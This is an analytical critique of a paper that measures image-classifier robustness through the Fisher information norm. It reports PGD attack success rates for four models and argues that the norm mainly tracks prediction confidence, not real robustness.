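*Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the quadratic to changes in a classifier's input. An attacker who alters an image slightly may be able to change the predicted label. The paper approximates the KL divergence between the predictions before and after the change by ½δᵀFδ, where δ is the change in the image and F is the Fisher matrix with respect to the pixels. It measures vulnerability by the largest eigenvalue of F, which it calls the norm of F.

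The approximation's error was checked on 500 small colour images, with pixel changes of up to 8/255 of the full range. The table lists the average norm, the part of the divergence that the quadratic approximation leaves out, and the success rate of PGD, a standard attack that refines the pixel changes step by step.

| Classifier | Norm of F | Missed by the quadratic | PGD success |
|---|---|---|---|
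| DenseNet121 | 2.18 | 0.0017 | 94.8% |
| ResNet18 | 0.77 | 0.00068 | 89.2% |
| ViT-B-16 | 0.61 | 0.000027 | 97.0% |
| VGG16 | 0.09 | 0.000058 | 56.0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the error is negligible because the missed part is less than 0.001 times the norm in every case. But the norm isn't the quantity being approximated. For these images, ½δᵀFδ can be as large as 1.5 times the norm, or close to zero if the change δ is in a direction that hardly affects the prediction. So the relative error could be tiny or very large, and we can't tell which from the published figures.

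A more basic difficulty is that F shrinks when the classifier is confident. Zhang and colleagues prove that the norm of F is at most the squared sensitivity of the logits times 2p(1−p), where p is the probability of the label that maximizes p(1−p). (Their main text omits the factor of 2, but the appendix includes it, and an example with two equally likely labels shows that it is necessary.) They interpret a small norm as a sign of a stable, robust region, but it may only mean that the other labels are still rare.

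Suppose the leading label's logit is 10 above its only rival's, and the gap closes at a constant rate of 20 per unit of distance in the most sensitive direction. The norm is then only 0.018, but a change of length 0.5 makes the two labels equally likely. The exact KL(old‖new) is 0.69 nats, about 300 times the quadratic approximation of 0.0023. Such a change can be well within the attacker's reach, because altering every pixel by 8/255 moves one of these images by a distance of 1.7.

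The norm correctly ranks VGG16 as the hardest of the four to attack. But VGG16's norm is 24 times smaller than DenseNet121's, and PGD still succeeds against it more than half the time. Zhang and colleagues' second measure, the average of one divided by the norm, exaggerates the effect of confidence further. It is 97,686 for VGG16 and 125 for ResNet18. An average as high as 97,686 requires at least one image with a norm of about 0.00001 or less, so a few very confident predictions could account for most of VGG16's apparent advantage.
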